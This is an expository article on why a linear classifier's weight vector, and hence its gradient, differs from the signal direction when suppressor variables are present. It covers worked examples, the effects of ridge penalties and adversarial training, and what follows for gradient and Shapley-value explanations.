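# Why a classifier's weight vector differs from the signal direction, and what this means for gradient-based explanations

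## Weight vectors, signals and gradients

A linear classifier multiplies each of a case's measurements by a fixed coefficient, sums the products, and adds a constant. It then assigns the case to one of two classes, depending on whether the total is above or below zero. Training sets the coefficients from labelled examples. Because each measurement has its own coefficient, people commonly use the coefficients to rank the measurements by importance, assuming that a large coefficient means the measurement is strongly related to the label.

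An input can have a large coefficient and no relation to the label, so reading coefficients as measures of that relation is often wrong. The coefficients specify how to compute the label from the data, and doing this well requires removing noise as well as picking up signal. The same problem affects explanations of neural networks, because many of them rely on gradients, and the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of coefficients.

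### The score and its gradient

Take a case with M measurements and write them as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_M). Papers call the measurements inputs, features or, in brain recording, channels. The classifier computes a score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M + b,

or w·x + b for short, and assigns the label y = +1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. The coefficients together form the weight vector w. The constant b only shifts the cut-off.

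The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes as that input increases and the others stay fixed. For a linear score, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, because xᵢ appears only in the term wᵢxᵢ. This derivative doesn't depend on the input values, so the gradient equals the weight vector for every case. For example, if f(x) = x₁ − x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score and raising x₂ by 0.1 subtracts 0.1, whether the case started at (3, 2) or at (−3, −2). The gradient of a curved function such as x₁x₂ changes from case to case, because it is (x₂, x₁).

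Many classifiers pass the score through a logistic function to get a probability p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times w, so it still points in the direction of w, but its length varies and is greatest at p = 0.5.

A saliency map shows the gradient of an image classifier as a picture, with one brightness value per pixel. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that for a linear classifier this map is just a picture of the weights. It is also the same for every image. The map can therefore be misread in the same ways as the weights.

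### Two channels, one signal

The smallest example of the problem comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Two sensors record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest s, for instance whether an experimental condition is present, together with a strong disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The second picks up the heartbeat alone:

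x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Because x₁ − x₂ = s, the best linear classifier has w = (1, −1). This gives both channels weights of the same size, even though channel 2 contains no signal.

For example, suppose s is the label (+1 or −1), d is +2 or −2, and the four combinations occur equally often.

| Label y = s | Heartbeat d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
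| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A classifier that uses only x₁, with a threshold at zero, gets the two middle rows wrong, and no other single threshold classifies all four rows correctly. A classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance, because x₂ is 2 and −2 equally often in both classes. The last column, which combines both channels, matches the label in every row.

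The signal direction, written a, is the direction in which the data move when the label changes and the heartbeat stays the same. Changing the label from −1 to +1 moves the data from (1, 2) to (3, 2), or from (−3, −2) to (−1, −2), depending on the heartbeat. In both cases x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ does not change, so a is (1, 0). The heartbeat moves the data along (1, 1). It is a distractor, which is structured variation that is unrelated to the label but overlaps with the signal.

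A step along the signal direction changes the score by w·a = 1. A step along the distractor direction changes it by 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight on channel 2 is −1 so that the distractor cancels. A step in channel 2 alone would lower the score by 1. The gradient correctly gives this response of the function, but no two rows of the table differ in channel 2 alone, because the heartbeat always enters both sensors.

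The two weights are equal in size only because of the signal strengths chosen in the example. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, derive the weights for arbitrary strengths. If x₁ = αs + βd and x₂ = γd, the weights that recover s are 1/α on the first channel and −β/(αγ) on the second. If the second sensor picks up the heartbeat at a tenth of the strength, its weight changes from −1 to −10. Reversing the sensor's polarity makes the weight positive. Channel 2 remains unrelated to the label in all these cases, so neither the size nor the sign of its weight is evidence about that relation. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the only safe inference from two nonzero weights is that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels.

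### Covariance

Covariance is the simplest measure of whether a quantity is related to the label. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over all cases, of the product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if these tendencies cancel out. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

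Each variable in the example averages zero, so the deviations are the numbers in the table. For x₁ and the label, the products are 3, −1, −1 and 3, which average to 1. For x₂ and the label, they are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which average to 0. For x₁ and x₂, they are 6, 2, 2 and 6, which average to 4.

| Covariance | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

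The four entries for x₁ and x₂ form the covariance matrix of the inputs. It is called the total covariance matrix because it uses deviations from the overall average. The within-class covariance matrix instead uses deviations from the average of each case's own class. Here the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting them leaves only the heartbeat, so all four entries become 4. The difference of means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points along the signal direction.

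The classifier uses the 4 that links x₁ to x₂. Channel 2 contains no information about the label, but it contains a lot about the part of channel 1 that interferes with classification.

Zero covariance is weaker than independence, because covariance can miss nonlinear relationships. In this example, x₂ is also independent of the label, because it has the same distribution in both classes.

### Forward models and backward models

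The vectors w and a belong to two different models of the same data. A forward model expresses the data as signal plus noise:

x = a y + noise.

For the two sensors, the equation is (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) d, where the noise d is the heartbeat. It describes how the data vary with the label but does not by itself imply that the label causes them. A backward model instead estimates the label from the data, ŷ = w·x, so every classifier is a backward model.

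Haufe et al. call the backward model's weight vector a filter, or extraction filter, and the forward model's signal direction a pattern, or activation pattern. Kindermans et al. and Wilming et al. also use "filter" and "pattern". Machine-learning texts often use "generative" and "discriminative" for roughly the same distinction between forward and backward models, and neuroscientists who work with known labels use "encoding" and "decoding".

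A filter and a pattern are easy to confuse because both have one entry per channel, but they need not look alike. The pattern is multiplied by the label to give that label's contribution to the data, while the filter is multiplied by the data to give the label. When the noise is the same in both classes, the best filter is proportional to the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the pattern. The size of a pattern entry is the strength of the signal in that channel, and its sign shows whether the channel goes up or down with the signal. A filter entry depends both on amplifying the signal and on suppressing everything else, and these two effects can't be separated by looking at the entry alone.

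### Suppressor variables in ordinary data

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, an input that is independent of the label but still improves prediction because it helps cancel a distractor in another input. Such inputs are also common in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it subtracts the baseline for the patient's age. If that baseline rises with age, age gets a negative weight, even though old and young people get the disease equally often. A doctor who read this weight as the effect of age on the disease would wrongly conclude that being young is a risk factor.

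In one sense the model clearly does "use" age, and this is the usual defence. But in the two-sensor example, x₂ has full weight and yet no statistical relation to the classifier's output, because the output x₁ − x₂ equals s, and s is independent of x₂. Using a similar example, the same paper questions what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, put figures on a second medical case. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, and the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The reading is

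G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast (average 60, standard deviation 25), Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast therefore adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.4 × 25 = 10, as much as the noise itself. Without any correction, the 40 points that separate patients with and without diabetes amount to about 2.8 standard deviations of the remaining variation. Subtracting 0.4·C removes the effect of breakfast and raises the separation to 4. So the best linear classifier puts a negative weight on carbohydrates, 0.4 times the size of its weight on glucose. Read as a fact about the disease, that weight would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

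Martin and Haufe note that the definitions of a suppressor in the literature partly contradict one another. Their own definition is wider than the one above because it also includes inputs that are themselves informative about the label. The advantage of the narrow definition is that it makes clear what an importance score should be, since any importance that an input independent of the label gets as a sign of the label is a mistake.

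### From psychometrics to neural networks

The phenomenon was known long before the present interest in explaining classifiers. In 1941 P. Horst noticed that a variable can be uncorrelated with the quantity being predicted and still improve the prediction through its correlation with other predictors. He named such variables suppressors. Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, trace the idea to him and describe how others extended it over the next fifty years.

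Brain imaging researchers met the same problem when they moved from testing one sensor at a time to training classifiers on many sensors together. They combine channels to cancel noise, but this also makes the weights hard to interpret. In a paper published in *NeuroImage* in February 2014, Haufe and colleagues criticised the "widespread misconception" that brain regions with large classifier weights are strongly related to the experimental condition. Their extreme example is a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function in question and miss tissue that does. The weights are enough for an engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, because the device only needs to decode accurately.

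Kindermans and colleagues then extended the argument to neural networks. They reason that a linear model is the simplest neural network, so a method that explains networks with millions of parameters should at least give the correct answer for a linear one. They built a version of the two-channel example, with the signal along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1), and showed that several popular methods for tracing a network's output back to its input return the filter (1, −1) when the network is linear. This does not prove that the methods fail on deep networks. If the signals inside a real network came with little structured noise, filter and pattern might nearly coincide, and the objection would matter much less in practice. But when Kindermans and colleagues examined the neurons of VGG16, an image-recognition network, they found that directions learned from the data captured more of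 the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did.

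## Why the best weights point away from the signal

In the two-sensor example, subtracting one channel from the other removes the heartbeat completely. Real noise usually comes from many sources, and no combination of channels removes all of it. The best weights therefore balance preserving the signal against reducing the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance in both classes, a short formula gives these weights exactly.

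### The formula

Start from the forward model x = a y + noise, where the label y is +1 or −1 and both values are equally common. The class means are then a and −a. Let the noise follow a Gaussian distribution, and write Σ for its covariance matrix, which is the within-class covariance matrix. In a class with mean μ, the probability density at a point x depends only on

D²(x, μ) = (x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ),

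and gets lower as D² gets larger. Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, and D is known as the Mahalanobis distance. It differs from ordinary distance in that a step counts for less in a direction where the noise varies a lot, because noise alone often produces steps of that size there.

To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should assign each case to the class whose mean is closer by this distance. A suitable score is D²(x, −a) − D²(x, a), which is positive when x is closer to a. Both squared distances contain the terms x·Σ⁻¹x and a·Σ⁻¹a, so these cancel, and 4(Σ⁻¹a)·x remains. The best score is therefore linear in the inputs. Since 2a is the difference of means, its weights are

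w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision. R. A. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA), from 1936, uses these weights. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the terms in x·Σ⁻¹x would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved.

Other training methods lead to the same direction. Logistic regression does so with enough data, because the log-odds of the two classes are linear in x. Haufe and colleagues point out that LDA is also a special case of least-squares regression. Least squares uses the total covariance matrix, which differs from Σ only by the variance that the signal adds along a, so only the length of w changes. In the table of covariances for the two sensors, the total matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and its inverse times (1, 0) is (1, −1), the weight vector found earlier by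 inspection.

Without Σ⁻¹, the weights would point along the difference of means. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a manual page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how to picture what the inverse does. LDA is equivalent to "sphering" the data and then picking the nearest class mean. Sphering stretches and squeezes the space until the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance in every direction. In the sphered space, the best weights do point along the difference of means. They stop matching in the original measurements because undoing the stretch lengthens the signal in the noisy directions and shortens the weights there.

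### A worked example

The second example of Haufe and colleagues has class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 again contains no information about the label. The noise has this covariance matrix in both classes:

| Within-class covariance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

To invert a two-by-two covariance matrix, swap the diagonal entries, reverse the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, here 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. Multiplying the result by the difference of means, (3, 0), gives

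w = (3/0.063) × (0.15, 0.30) ≈ (7.1, 14.3) ∝ (1, 2).

The classifier gives the channel with no signal twice the weight of the channel that carries the signal. The signal direction is (1, 0), and the weight vector is 63 degrees away from it. Haufe and colleagues chose the covariances to produce these round weights, but the matrix is not unusual. The within-class correlation between the two channels is −0.77.

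The factor of 2 comes from predicting one channel's noise from the other's. Within each class, x₁ and x₂ tend to move in opposite directions, and the best linear prediction of the noise in x₁ is (−0.30/0.15)x₂ = −2x₂. If x₂ is 0.2, the noise has probably lowered x₁ by about 0.4. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ removes the predicted noise, which reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 0.30²/0.15 = 0.42, while the class means stay 3 apart. The carbohydrate correction in the blood-glucose example, 0.4 times the intake, follows from the same rule.

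With a cut-off at zero, the accuracy of a linear score is Φ(w·a / √(w·Σw)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The numerator is the distance from each class's mean score to the cut-off, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the noise in the score.

| Score | Class mean to cut-off | Noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy | Correlation with the label in Haufe et al.'s sample |
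|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.01 | 93.1% | 0.83 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.39 | 50% | 0.04 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1.5 | 0.65 | 99.0% | 0.92 |

The true correlation for x₂ is zero, and the 0.04 is sampling error. Channel 2 is useless on its own, but including it cuts the errors from about 7 in 100 to 1 in 100.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, solve the same problem for any noise. If the two channels have noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only channel 1 contains the signal, then

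w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

The suppressor's weight is zero only if c is zero. As with the two sensors, its sign and its size relative to w₁ depend only on the noise. Combining the channels reduces the noise variance to s₁²(1 − c²), so the correlation makes the classifier more accurate, but it also moves the weights away from the signal direction.

The two inputs can also come from the same sensor at different times. In a third example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier detects a brain response to a stimulus from activity before and after the stimulus. Slow drifts affect both intervals, so the difference between them is a much better indicator than the later interval alone. The classifier therefore gives the earlier interval a large weight, and someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

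The opposite error is to take a zero weight as evidence that a channel lacks the signal. If the covariance matrix of the worked example stays the same but the signal lies along (1.02, −0.30), the signal reaches both channels, yet the formula gives weights proportional to (1, 0). Channel 2 differs between the classes only by the amount one would predict from x₁, so it adds nothing once x₁ is known.

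### When the two directions agree

The weight vector Σ⁻¹a points along the signal a exactly when Σa does. This makes a an eigenvector of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, a direction that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning. In the data, this happens exactly when no linear combination of the inputs perpendicular to the signal helps predict the noise along the signal. If any such combination helps, the best classifier uses it, and its weights no longer point along the signal.

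In the worked example, the noise variance is 1.11 along one eigenvector of Σ, (1, −0.31), and only 0.057 along the other, (0.31, 1). The signal lies 17 degrees from the noisy direction and 73 degrees from the quiet one. Multiplying the signal by Σ⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the noise variance there. For a signal of length 1, the component along the noisy direction shrinks from 0.95 to 0.86, and the component along the quiet direction grows from 0.30 to 5.3. The resulting weights are only 9 degrees from the quiet direction, where the signal is smaller but larger relative to the noise.

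If the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance in every channel, every direction is an eigenvector, so any signal satisfies the condition. In a more realistic case, the noise is uncorrelated but its variance differs between channels, and each weight is the corresponding entry of the signal divided by that channel's noise variance. The weights have the correct signs and are zero where the signal is zero, but a noisy channel gets a smaller weight than a quiet one with the same amount of signal. For example, with a signal of (1, 1) and noise variances of 1 and 4, the weights are proportional to (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from the signal direction.

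Haufe and colleagues write that the weights can be read directly when the channels are uncorrelated, and that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition. Uncorrelated channels do give the weights the same zeros and signs as the signal, but the relative sizes match only if the variances are also equal. The weights can also point in the signal direction when the channels are correlated. For example, if both channels have noise variance 2 and covariance 1, a signal of (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the noise covariance matrix, so the weights are proportional to (1, 1). This requires a coincidence between the signal and the noise, so nobody should count on it without checking the covariance matrix.

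The angle also depends on the units. Many people divide each input by its overall standard deviation before training. In the worked example, these standard deviations are 1.81 and 0.39. The weights for the rescaled inputs are proportional to (1, 0.43), which is only 23 degrees from the signal, yet the classifier makes the same decisions. An angle between weights and signal is therefore meaningful only for a stated scaling of the inputs, but the weight on channel 2 stays nonzero under any rescaling.

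### Turning the distractor and turning the signal

Kindermans and colleagues use the extreme case, with a single distractor and no other noise, to ask what determines the direction of the weights. As before, the weights must give 0 along the distractor and 1 along the signal, and in two dimensions only one weight vector does both. With the signal along (1, 0), turning the distractor gives:

| Distractor direction | Weights | Angle between weights and signal |
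|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | 27° |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 45° |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 63° |

The signal direction is the same in every row, but the weights change with the distractor and are always at right angles to it. The closer the distractor's direction is to the signal's, the larger the angle between the weights and the signal. If the signal and distractor had the same direction, no weights could separate them.

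If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal doubles in strength to (2, 0), the weights halve to (0.5, −0.5) but keep their direction. Kindermans and colleagues add that even changing the signal's direction alters only the length and sign of the weights. For example, a signal of (3, 1) also gives (0.5, −0.5). These two signals produce the same classifier, so we need the data to tell which one it detects.

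The result for signal strength is general, because multiplying a by a number multiplies Σ⁻¹a by the same number. The result for signal direction holds exactly only in two dimensions with a single distractor, where only one line is perpendicular to the distractor. With the Gaussian noise of the worked example, the effect depends on which way the signal turns. Turning the signal 90 degrees, from channel 1 to channel 2, turns the weights only 10 degrees. Turning it 17 degrees the other way aligns it with the noisy eigenvector, and the weights turn 81 degrees to align with it too. So when there is noise in every direction, the signal direction does affect the weights, but often in a way that is hard to guess from the weights alone.

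### What a ridge penalty does to the angle

Unstructured noise affects the weights differently from a distractor. Suppose each channel also has its own noise, with variance k, independent of everything else. No choice of weights can cancel this noise, because the noise in one channel cannot be predicted from the others. Kindermans and colleagues note that it acts like a penalty on large weights and draws the weight vector towards the signal. Adding this noise changes Σ in the formula to Σ + kI, where I is the identity matrix.

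A ridge penalty produces the same matrix without any extra noise. It adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, and so favours small weights. As Haufe and colleagues show, the penalised weights are

w ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

For the worked example this gives weights proportional to (0.15 + k, 0.30).

| Penalty k | Weights, with w₁ set to 1 | Angle to the signal | Accuracy |
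|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 99.0% |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | 97.7% |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 15° | 94.6% |
| Very large | (1, 0) in the limit | 0° | 93.1% |

As k grows, the weights turn towards the signal and the accuracy falls towards that of channel 1 alone. For any covariance matrix, unless the two directions already agree, a larger k reduces the angle between them and, when the covariances are known exactly, lowers the accuracy. Some versions of LDA use shrinkage, which blends Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix and moves the weights along the same path. In the example, a blend with 20% of the identity matrix, scaled to the average noise variance, corresponds to a k of about 0.15.

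Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularization, the general name for such penalties, cannot make a classifier's weights more interpretable. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a table in which the angle falls from 63 to 15 degrees. In their own 64-channel simulation, penalized weights also resembled the true signal more than unpenalized ones did, though large weights remained where there was no signal.

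But they are right that a nonzero weight doesn't show that a channel contains signal. Channel 2 has a nonzero weight for every finite k, although it never contains signal. Someone who sees the weights (1, 0.26) cannot tell whether channel 2 has a weak signal of its own or the 0.26 is what remains of a noise correction. Practitioners also normally choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. With plenty of data, that penalty is close to zero and barely changes the weights. With little data, a larger penalty can improve accuracy, and Haufe and colleagues call regularization indispensable in that case, but for estimating the label, not for interpreting the weights.

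Penalties that favour sparse weights, with many exact zeros, can remove a suppressor altogether, but they do not reliably identify the channels that contain signal. In the worked example, a strong enough penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights (the lasso) sets the weight on channel 2 to zero, which happens to be right because that channel contains no signal. But if the signal lies along (1.02, −0.30), the weights are (1, 0) with or without the penalty, so channel 2 is left out although it contains signal. More generally, Haufe and colleagues point out that sparse weights can extract a signal spread over many channels, and dense weights can extract a signal confined to one. A constraint on w therefore does not express the belief that the signal is sparse, which is a belief about a.

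### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the weights for a different purpose, which is to prepare the classifier for an attacker who can shift each input vector slightly to cause an error. If the attacker can choose any shift of length up to ε, the worst shift lowers the score of a positive case by ε times the length of w, so adversarial training penalizes long weight vectors.

The weights (1, 2) are vulnerable to this. Although the class means are 1.5 from the origin, a shift of length 1.5/√5 = 0.67 along (1, 2) moves a mean across the boundary. A classifier that uses only channel 1 would require a shift of 1.5. The accurate classifier depends on small differences in a direction where the data hardly vary, and an attacker can easily produce them.

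Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the exact solution, simplified from earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. For class means a and −a, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(a − z),

where z is the permitted shift that brings a closest to the origin in Mahalanobis distance. In effect, the attacker moves the two class means towards each other, and the best defence is the ordinary formula applied to the moved means. When the limit is on the ordinary length of the shift, solving for z gives z = kw for some k that grows with ε. Substituting this into the formula gives w = (Σ + kI)⁻¹a. This is the ridge formula again, so the best defence against such attacks moves the weights along exactly the path in the last table.

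| Largest shift ε | Best weights under attack | Equivalent k | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy of (1, 2) under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.37 | (1, 1) | 0.15 | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| 0.80 | (1, 0.26) | 1 | 76.5% | 33.0% |

Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar result by another route in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their learner estimates the class means and the covariance matrix by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the observed data are most probable, and then classifies with Σ⁻¹ times the estimated mean. In the adversarial version, it chooses the values that do best after an attacker has shifted the data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for small attacks the estimated means remain correct and only the covariance matrix changes, to

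Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. The eigenvectors stay the same. The noise variance along each one rises by between 1/λ, in the quietest directions, and 2/λ, in the noisiest, so the result is close to a ridge penalty. With 1/λ = 0.15, the weights in the worked example turn from 63 to 40 degrees. That figure is only an illustration, because the proof limits the average size of the attack and not its size in each case. The difference disappears as the number of inputs grows, but two inputs are few.

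The same analysis gives a limit on the angle between the weights and the signal. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance over all directions, the cosine of the largest possible angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the worked example, κ is about 20, so the largest possible angle is 65 degrees, and the actual angle is 63. Adversarial training makes the variances more equal, which lowers κ and the largest possible angle. Ilyas and colleagues' theorem about gradients covers only this worst case over all possible signals. The exact ridge form gives a stronger result, in which the angle itself falls for every signal that is not an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

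They also show that, for a given total amount of noise, their standard classifier is least vulnerable when the noise has the same variance in every direction. The weights then point in the same direction as the signal, whatever that direction is. In this setting, very unequal noise is therefore a common source of misleading weights and vulnerability to small shifts.

This helps to explain why researchers have found the gradients of adversarially trained models easier to interpret. In the linear case, however, adversarial training produces a different classifier, which cancels less noise and makes more errors on unaltered data. Its gradient is closer to the signal direction but does not explain the decisions of the standard classifier, which still relies on channel 2. Ilyas and colleagues draw a related conclusion for models in general, arguing that as long as a model relies on features that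 small shifts can change, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

The kind of attack also matters. Dan and colleagues' theorem also covers attackers who can shift every input separately by up to ε. In the worked example, the weight on channel 2 then falls to exactly zero at an ε of about 0.34 and stays there, so the weights coincide with the signal direction. As with the lasso, this doesn't happen in every problem. Dan and colleagues describe one where every input contains a signal of equal strength and the attacker can shift each input by exactly that strength. The attacker can then erase the signal, so no classifier does better than chance, and the formula gives every input a weight of zero.

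## Deciding whether to ask about the model or about the data

A reader needs the weight vector to learn how editing one input number changes the model's output, and the signal direction to learn where in the data the label shows up. Neither is enough for changing the label itself, for example preventing a disease and not just lowering its predicted probability. That also requires a causal model, which states what affects what in the world.

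### Editing a number and changing the world

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues give an example that separates these questions. Channel 1 records the label minus channel 2, so x₁ = y − x₂, and channel 2 is independent of the label. This is the two-sensor example with the sign of the disturbance reversed. The best weights are (1, 1), because x₁ + x₂ = y, and the signal direction is (1, 0). If channel 2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally common cases:

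| Label y | x₂ | x₁ = y − x₂ | Score x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose someone edits the second input in the top row from +1 to −1 just before it reaches the classifier. The inputs are then (0, −1), so the score drops from 1 to −1 and the decision flips, as a weight of 1 implies. Suppose instead that the disturbance behind channel 2 really reverses. Channel 1 picks up the same disturbance, so it rises from 0 to 2. The case moves to the second row, and the score is still 1. Haufe and colleagues note that no real change in channel 2 can affect this classifier's output.

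Neither change affects the label, because in this example the label is a cause of channel 1, and forcing an effect to a new value doesn't change its cause. But the four rows aren't enough to tell whether the label causes channel 1 or channel 1 causes the label. The same data could come from a heated room, where x₁ is the warmth from the heater, x₂ is the warmth the weather adds, and y is the room's temperature, each measured from its average. Someone sets a thermostat to warm or cool at random, and the thermostat adjusts the heater until the room reaches that setting, which again gives x₁ = y − x₂. The weights and the signal direction are also the same as before, but overriding the heater changes the room's temperature, which is now the label.

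### The case for reporting what the model does

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the true features of an object from the inputs that an algorithm receives. The two normally have the same values, but an edit changes only the input. The inputs cause the output because the algorithm computes the output from them alone, so the effect of an edit on the output does not depend on how the true features affect each other.

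The distinction between asking about the model and asking about the data appears in a dispute about Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. When the inputs of a case are revealed one at a time, the expected output can change at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Computing the expected output from only some of the inputs requires filling in the rest, which can be done in two ways. The interventional version draws the missing inputs from their usual distribution, whatever the known values are. The observational version draws them only from cases that match the known values, so it keeps the correlations between inputs.

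Janzing and colleagues give a counterexample to the observational version in which two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and the model returns the first and never uses the second. When both are 1, the observational version gives the second input a score of ¼, because knowing its value reveals the first, while the interventional version gives it 0. They conclude that the interventional version is right, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, by making it more observational.

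For a linear model, the interventional score of an input is its weight times its distance from the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). In the top row of the table, channel 1 scores 0 and channel 2 scores 1. Janzing and colleagues do not discuss suppressors, but these scores are correct by their criterion, because the classifier uses channel 2 and editing that channel flips the decision. By the same criterion, a suppressor's weight correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to interpret that weight as describing how the suppressor relates to the label.

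Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both kinds of explanation are useful and that the choice between them should depend on the application. Someone refused a loan by a bank wants to know what to change to get a different decision from that bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response is not interested in the particular model, since many models would fit the data equally well, so the explanation should be true to the data.

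To test the first claim, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then changed up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result nearly follows from the definition, because wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is how much a linear score falls when input i moves to its average. The experiment also did not measure whether an applicant who made such changes would be more likely to repay.

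The biological case used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The lasso model trained on this data tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational values spread credit over the whole group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. An elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with a ridge penalty and so spreads the weights themselves, did about as well with interventional values. This took seconds to compute, while the observational values took six hours.

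The observational version does not solve the suppressor problem. The gene experiment could not reveal this because the best possible predictor there uses only the 40 genes, so no other gene can act as a suppressor. The top row of the table shows the problem. Seeing only x₁ = 0 leaves the label undecided, and so does seeing only x₂ = 1. Whichever input comes second settles the label, and each comes second in half of the orders, so the observational version gives each channel ½. Wilming and colleagues derive both versions for Gaussian noise and find that both generally give a suppressor a nonzero score.

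The interventional version has its own drawback, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It combines inputs without regard to their correlations, so it can evaluate the model on cases that never occur. For example, changing x₂ to +1 in the second row of the table gives the inputs (2, 1) and a score of 3, which no real case has.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that a report on the model alone rarely serves the purposes people use explanations for. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when that feature is statistically dependent on the label. It may still leave some dependent features unmarked. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for three common purposes: checking models and data for faults, making scientific discoveries,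 and finding out what to change to get a different outcome.

When experts check a model, they compare the highlighted features with what they already know. A radiologist who sees a cancer model highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject the model, although it may use that tissue only as a suppressor, to correct its measurement of the relevant tissue. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs. An expert may also be looking for a confounder, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on images of one class. If a method highlights both suppressors and confounders, the expert can't tell from the highlighting which of the two they have found.

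In discovery research, if a list of important genes includes suppressors, some of the follow-up experiments will be on genes unrelated to the disease.

Many people choose interventions using counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision. In the top row of the table, the inputs are (0, 1) and the nearest point on the decision boundary is (−0.5, 0.5), so the recommended change is the same for both channels. Wilming and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise, too, the smallest change always involves the suppressor if the noise is correlated. Such a change alters the model's output but not the label, and Haufe and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it to try to change the label. The association property would rule out channel 2 as a target, but not channel 1, which depends on the label but does not affect it. This is one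 reason why the property is not sufficient.

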